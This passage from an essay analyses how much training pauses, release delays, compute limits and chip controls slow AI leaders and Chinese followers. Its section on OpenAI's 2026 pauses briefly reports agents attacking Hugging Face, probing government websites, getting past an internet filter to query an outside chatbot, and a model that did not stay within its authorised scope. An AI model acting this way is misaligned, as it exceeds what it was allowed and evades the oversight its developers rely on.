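|---|---|---|
| Methods and chips both advance as usual | 12 months | none |
| Methods at half speed, chips as usual | 8.7 months | 3.3 months |
| Both at half speed | 6 months | 6 months |
| Methods as usual, no new chips | 6.5 months | 5.5 months |
| No new methods, chips as usual | 5.5 months | 6.5 months |

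The split between methods and compute is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range for methods alone is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the lasting delay in the bottom row could be anywhere from 2 to 11 months.

Even in the top row, the pause delays some capabilities. If the first new model takes three months to train, it arrives in month 15 and is as good as a model would have been in month 15 without a pause. A capability that the leaders would have reached in month 3 comes a year late, and one they would have reached in month 12 comes three months late. But 15 months of progress then arrives at once, and nobody has had a chance to study the models in between, which is a serious drawback if the pause was meant to let people prepare.

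One answer to the rebound argument is that companies wouldn't save up so much during a pause. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and now spends nearly $40 billion a year. Investors who expected no better model for two years would be unlikely to fund growth like that. The leaders would still earn money from their existing models, but less once followers offered equally good ones for free.

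This answer is much more convincing for a long or open-ended pause than for a short one. A company that only has to wait until January has no reason to cancel a data centre. It might even order more chips, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could stockpile them. If the leaders did cut their orders, chip makers would look for other customers, possibly including followers.

Companies also can't immediately use everything they saved up during a pause. Running one training job across many more chips than before is a difficult engineering problem. Some ideas from small experiments will fail in a large model, and the company has to find out which. Data-centre space and electricity take time to arrange, so the money saved doesn't turn into computing power on the day the pause ends.

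Scale-dependence makes methods harder to improve during the pause, but it makes stored methods and stored chips more powerful in combination. In the extreme model above, where capability starts at 100, quadrupling only the methods leaves it at 100, quadrupling only the compute raises it to 400, and quadrupling both raises it to 1,600. A leader that had kept its researchers busy and its chip orders in place would get the largest jump.

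If the leaders pause for a few months but keep up research and chip purchases, most of the delay would probably disappear within a model or two. After a year's pause in which research slowed by half, 3 to 6 months of the delay might last. The earlier estimate that a 12-month pause would delay the frontier by 7 to 12 months assumed that the leaders resumed at their old speed. If they rebound instead, the delay would be that long when the pause ends and then shrink.

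## How different kinds of pause affect followers

Most of the calculations so far assume that every leading lab stops training at once, which has never happened. In 2026, individual companies paused for weeks at a time, Anthropic withheld a finished model from the public for months, and the US government tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese labs can rent. A single company's pause might barely affect a follower, but losing its chips certainly would.

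### When one company stops

OpenAI paused twice in 2026. In August it was still dealing with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and it had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, that might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

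The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and then all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, until it was confident that it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was releasing models again by late November, when Mowshowitz's *AI #196* noted the arrival of Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

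Other developers kept releasing models. DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August, during the first pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

The leading AI labs all seemed quiet for a few weeks in August 2026. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that they seemed to have slowed down, although they had no formal agreement to do so. He thought they might have been frightened by their own models, but might also have been cutting costs before going public or have run out of computing power. The American labs had released newer models by mid-September, so the lull was too short for a Chinese lab to take the lead.

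Anthropic's delay was longer. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also started to require computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models, and is reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks.

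Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. If they and the hundred or so people following them stay in that work, their absence from their old teams could affect Anthropic for longer than the six weeks will.

During the delay, Anthropic kept selling models and doing smaller experiments. Tech Trenches points out that it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so a Chinese lab that wanted to copy Anthropic had a better model to copy than before the delay. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Google published *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* on 18 November, and the model scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, four points below Fable 5.2. The Free Press Journal counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, though Freedom Bunker dates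 the first of them a couple of weeks later.

### Whether anyone can check

Outsiders know about the Anthropic delay only from Anthropic. The best evidence that it is real comes from the company's stock market listing documents, in which Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. It also listed slower progress than competitors as a risk. Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, concedes that a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk and believes that Anthropic did reschedule something.

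*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which doesn't show how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some other models. If so, it might have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter expects that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause.

An evaluator inside the company could settle the question by comparing the plans with the records of what ran on the chips. METR researchers who were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). On the central estimate, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 equals about 12 weeks at the 2025 speed, minus whatever the smaller experiments recover.

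### What the arithmetic says about one company

In the earlier calculation, *H* was the number of months before a follower passed the frozen frontier. If only one company stops, *H* is the time until its nearest rival passes it. Suppose Anthropic is in front and stops for six weeks. If its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the world frontier is delayed by two weeks. If the rival is already level, there is no delay. The delay is the full six weeks only if no rival passes Anthropic in that time.

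If only Anthropic pauses, Chinese labs lose even less, because they can learn from Google and OpenAI in the meantime. The pause would delay their learning only if Anthropic's next model would have been the best available.

If pretraining takes three months and the model then takes as long to reach customers as Mythos did, a run that started in mid-November would have led to a release in about June 2027. Starting the run six weeks later would move the release to late July. A Chinese lab that depended entirely on Anthropic would therefore have no reason to slow down before next summer.

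OpenAI's pauses involved reinforcement learning, which comes later in a model's development, so they could affect followers sooner. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, outsiders lost a model they would otherwise have been using in October. But they still had Astra, Opus 5.5 and Argon, and OpenAI offered a replacement within about two months.

### Holding back a finished model

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, with a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Romero (2026) suggests in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that OpenAI was cautious because it didn't know what GPT-2 could do, whereas Anthropic held Mythos back because it knew exactly what that model could do.

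Delaying a model's release slows followers who learn from its answers more than followers who can work from the paper. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights but described the method, and the model was cheap enough for outsiders to train from scratch without querying the original. Two recent graduates had published a replica by August 2019, so the delay held followers back for less time than OpenAI intended.

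Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* calls Anthropic's Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld entirely from the public. Anthropic's staff had access in February. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, the company gave it to roughly 50 partners in April, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to let them find and fix flaws in their software. Ordinary customers got a model of the same class in June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards against hacking.

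In April, Mythos was well ahead of anything its rivals sold. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists scores on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, of 77.8% for Mythos and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta released Muse Spark one day after the Mythos announcement, but Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI was close to releasing a large new model, code-named Spud.

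On 21 October, Amodei told Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI in a reply on X that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He didn't say exactly how long the lead was, how much of it Anthropic lost, or which rival gained. He was defending Anthropic's safety record by listing nine decisions that had cost it money, so he had some reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

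He must mostly mean the lead that customers could see. Anthropic's own researchers had been using the model since February, so holding it back wouldn't have slowed their work on the next one much, except by reducing the income that pays for it. The lost sales may also have been smaller than they look. R&D World says a shortage of computing power probably helped shape the decision, since Anthropic was already limiting how some subscribers could use Claude. If so, Anthropic couldn't have served some of the extra demand even if it had released the model.

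### What Chinese labs did without Mythos

Chinese developers kept releasing models while Mythos was private. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April and GLM-5.2 in June, all well short of the frontier. Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 about five weeks after ordinary customers got access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos.

The effect of Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos depends on how Moonshot improved K3, which is disputed. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* identifies as Fable. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes the improvement to changes in the model's architecture. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot had to wait for Anthropic's release, and K3 would probably have come out sooner,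 or been better, if Anthropic had released Mythos in February. If Moonshot is right, the hold made no difference to K3.

Five weeks is too short for Moonshot to have pretrained a model of K3's size after seeing Fable, but long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stages of training, known as post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing access to American models' outputs mainly affects post-training, while losing rented chips affects the big pretraining runs. So distillation could have improved K3 a good deal even if most of K3's training didn't use Fable's answers.

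In October Anthropic said that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos and six months after anyone outside the company did. According to the Manhattan Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 therefore arrived about when that estimate would predict, and its timing doesn't suggest that the hold delayed it much.

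### ChinaTalk's case for release delays

ChinaTalk still thinks holding models back for longer would probably preserve America's real lead, and might widen it. Suppose Chinese labs gain about six months of progress by learning from American ones. If American labs keep each model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The publicly available American and Chinese models might look as close as ever while the unreleased American ones pull ahead.

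ChinaTalk puts Chinese labs' lag at seven months by release date and nine in reality. If Chinese labs always matched a model seven months after its release, each extra month a lab held a model back before release would add a month to the real lag. But they could match it in about 13 months with only their own chips and ideas, so holding it back longer can't extend the lag beyond that.

| American labs hold each model for | Real Chinese lag | Gap the public sees |
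|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 8 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |

On these assumptions, holding models for six months instead of two delays followers by four months without reducing American customers' advantage over Chinese customers. Holding them for longer than six months doesn't delay followers any further, and each extra month only makes the American products look worse. If the hold lasted more than 13 months, Chinese labs would release each level of capability first.

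This illustration makes release delays look more effective than they are, because Chinese labs also learn from gossip, published ideas and theft, which a release date doesn't control. Partners can leak too. Tech Trenches says that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Capabilities also keep growing during a release delay, because the lab can use the private model for its own research. For that reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing, though it thinks American regulation is heading towards them and that a government could combine them with limits on training.

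China has delayed its own companies' releases. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies held back releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Sheehan says this did slow things down. DeepSeek still rivalled the best American models early in 2025.

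### Less compute for every American lab

ChinaTalk considers a limit on all American labs that would restrict either their compute or their use of AI in research. It argues that America would probably stay ahead, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of its chips would set a lab back by relatively few steps. At the earlier conversion rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, halving every American lab's compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

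Others, including Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought, have laid out how America might pace AI, and ChinaTalk thinks many of these proposals fit one of its two scenarios. The AI Futures Project has published four options. The simplest is a temporary halt in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies could not train frontier models during the halt, but they might stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

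The group's next option would let training continue on a small scale. At least 70% of a company's compute would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work. If it used the safety compute to improve its models, competitors could read that research too. The group assumes that some of the safety compute would still end up improving capabilities, raising the effective share for capabilities to about 10%.

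That would be a much deeper cut than ChinaTalk seems to have in mind. Suppose the labs now spend half their compute on research and training. Reducing that share to 10% would be a fivefold cut, equivalent to about seven and a half months on the same conversion. A lead of six or seven months would eventually disappear. If Chinese labs could no longer gain anything from distillation, a 13-month lead would shrink to about five and a half months.

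The plan could also make distillation easier, because companies required to sell 70% of their compute would sell far more model outputs. The AI Futures Project proposes forbidding American companies to train on those outputs, but a Chinese lab with enough false accounts would have more of them to collect.

The group would prefer to limit risk, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. In its example, racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and careful regulation could cut that to around 40% while keeping America ahead of China. Three companies at 1% a month would reach roughly 40% in 18 months. The group more or less acknowledges that an airline regulator would find these risks far too high, but followers limit how long America can take. The group would aim for a lower risk if China adopted similar rules.

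### Waiting before AI helps build AI

The AI Futures Project would also consider restricting companies to models at least nine months old for AI research. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would be milder, though an agency could extend it. It would apply only to frontier models much more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic's 14-day trial starts when training finishes, and the exemption for safety work covers only models that the company has confirmed are safe to use internally.

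During the wait, a company's researchers go on using the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. If a new model would make research a fifth faster, a 14-day wait loses about three days of progress at the old speed, and a 90-day wait loses 18. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait loses the full 90 days. The rule therefore slows a company substantially only if AI speeds up research as much as people fear. The AI Futures Project counts this as a point in favour of such rules, since even people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development could accept one.

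METR's report gives a rough idea of how much a total ban on using AI for research would slow a company. It attributes around 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to the company's own use of AI. If Anthropic now moves at twice its earlier speed, without that help it would move at about 1.2 times its earlier speed, a cut of 40%. METR measured well-specified tasks at one company, and its range was wide, so the real figure could easily be half or double that.

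Under a national rule with a nine-month wait, a Chinese lab seven months behind could use its own equivalent of an American model for AI research two months before the American lab could use the original. It might not have to wait that long. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude, so a Chinese researcher could buy time on a new American model as soon as it went on sale, while its makers still had to use an older one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be safely shorter than the gap, but the grey-market problem would remain.

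The government could keep new models away from Chinese labs for longer by also making companies delay public release until the wait is over. But then the public would no longer get models before companies use them for research, which the AI Futures Project sees as a benefit of its rule because it gives society more time to react.

Someone also has to decide which work counts as AI research. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides this for itself, and that nobody has promised to check the 14 days or publish a log of what the new model did. The AI Futures Project would have auditors with wide access to the company decide. It would like to exempt safety work, but would drop the exemption if companies abused it. Amodei's speed limit has no bill text or sponsor in Congress so far.

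There is no agreed way to measure the speed of the frontier either. Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where it is. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds. The AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index instead, with some private tests so that companies can't train for it.

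### Restricting chips

Export controls slow followers directly. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. Some overseas data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case.

The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. By the earlier conversion, losing the remote access would add only about 1.4 months to America's lead, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to 2.8 months.

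Companies vary widely around these averages. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese ones. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Since Moonshot has published some of the best open weights, people who wait for free models would notice that delay more than any change in the national average.

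Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule in November, and one source said the new rule could push it into 2027. Zhipu had expected to release the model in the month the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly have caused the whole delay. Companies may also find ways around the rule. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, says in *America's new chip controls* that middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. China could also let in some of the Nvidia H200 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong.

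To enforce chip controls, America has to know where the chips are and who is really renting them. This is much easier than policing a pause, which would require looking inside Chinese training runs. In his commentary on the November essay, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security export-control bills.

### Restricting open weights

An American ban on publishing powerful weights would do little about the models that most worry people, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. It would mainly stop companies such as Amazon and Thinking Machines, which are further behind, from releasing their models. The Manhattan Institute instead wants the government to require regular releases of capable open-weight models from labs that seek an antitrust exemption to cooperate against theft and distillation. Each model would first have to pass independent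 risk tests. These releases might win customers back from Chinese models, but they would also give every follower free American models to distill from.

Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese lab from publishing its weights. Reuters reported in July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's article *China's Mythos Moment*. The article describes three ways China might handle its first model as capable as Mythos: the developer could publish the weights as usual, the developer could release the model first to ministries and trusted companies, or the state could keep the model secret.

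Xi Jinping spoke in favour of open source days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, as ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind. She expects Beijing would then close things down rather than tell other countries what had happened.

If the Chinese government made labs wait six months before publishing their models, small groups that can't train their own would get each capability about six months later, unless somebody else published an equivalent first. The labs themselves wouldn't slow down. Early public releases would be easy to detect, because anyone can see whether a model is available to download. But even one early release couldn't be undone, and a secret copy given to a friendly government or a criminal group might never be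 discovered.

### An agreement with China

An international pause is the only kind that could hold back the leaders and their strongest followers for years. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in June two senior people at Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or slow down. China showed little interest when Amodei made a similar call in September. The state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", and Schaefer says that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

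The two governments would have to check much more than companies' own reports. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the network traffic of data centres, and modifications that let chips run models but not train them. If the governments had to pause before this equipment was ready, each might have to switch off most of its chips. They would also have to find any chips that the other side had hidden from the agreement, which the group calls dark compute.

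The longer an agreement to pause is supposed to last, the better its enforcers need to be at finding hidden compute. Suppose a country hid a tenth of the compute that went into the best model, and better methods cut the compute needed to match that model sixfold each year. The country could secretly build an equal model in about 15 months, and then go further. At a threefold annual reduction, it would need about 25 months. A six-month agreement could therefore tolerate a fair amount of cheating, but under a ten-year agreement, enforcers would have to find much smaller clusters or restrict research into methods too.

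The AI Futures Project's longer plan has each side threaten to destroy the other's compute, to guard against a rebound if a long agreement collapsed. It may be harder to win support for this threat than for the pause.

### Why 2026 can't settle it

None of the training pauses of 2026 lasted long enough to have a measurable effect. Six weeks is shorter than the usual gap between new models from the two leading American companies. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, and the progress expected in that time is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score on the Epoch index.

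In the last few months of the year, the American labs hid more of their models' reasoning, the US government restricted chip rentals, and Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index. If Chinese models fall further behind in early 2027, any of these changes could be the reason, while Anthropic's delay will barely have had time to contribute.

A slowdown among followers may cause a pause at a leading lab, rather than the other way around. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic felt able to slow down because Chinese labs were already falling behind, after Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. Anyone who later finds that Chinese progress slowed around the time of the delay would have to rule out this explanation before crediting the delay.

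The Mythos hold comes closest to a real test because it lasted longer and kept a much better model away from followers. But the leaders were still training, so a release delay like this tests only whether followers need new models to learn from. Nobody knows when K3 or GLM-5.3 would have appeared if Anthropic had released Mythos in February.

The estimates below therefore come from the arithmetic, not from measured effects. They leave out any rebound after the pause.

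| Kind of pause | Who slows down | By roughly how much | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader stops training for 6 weeks | That company, and the frontier if the company is ahead | Frontier: 0–6 weeks; followers: almost nothing | Rivals keep going and followers can learn from them |
| Leaders hold finished models for 6 months instead of 2 | Followers and the public | Followers: up to 4 months | Followers need released models to learn from, but could manage alone in 13 months |
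| All American labs stop training for 12 months | The frontier, and perhaps followers | Frontier: 7–12 months; followers: 0–6 months for a capability six months beyond today's | Chinese labs pass the frozen frontier in 7–13 months |
| All American labs lose half their compute | American labs, and followers a little | America's lead shrinks by about 3 months | A doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months |
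| Labs wait 60–90 days before using a new model for AI research | The labs under the rule | 12–18 days per new model, or up to the full wait | The new model would speed up research by a fifth, or would double its speed |
| America cuts off rented chips, or rented and smuggled ones | Chinese labs, especially Moonshot | 1.4–2.8 months on average | Enforcement works and Chinese chips don't fill the gap |
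| China delays open-weight releases by 6 months | Small groups everywhere | Up to 6 months | Nobody leaks the weights or publishes an equivalent |
| America and China both stop | Leaders and their strongest followers | As long as the agreement holds | Each side can find hidden chips, and no third country catches up |
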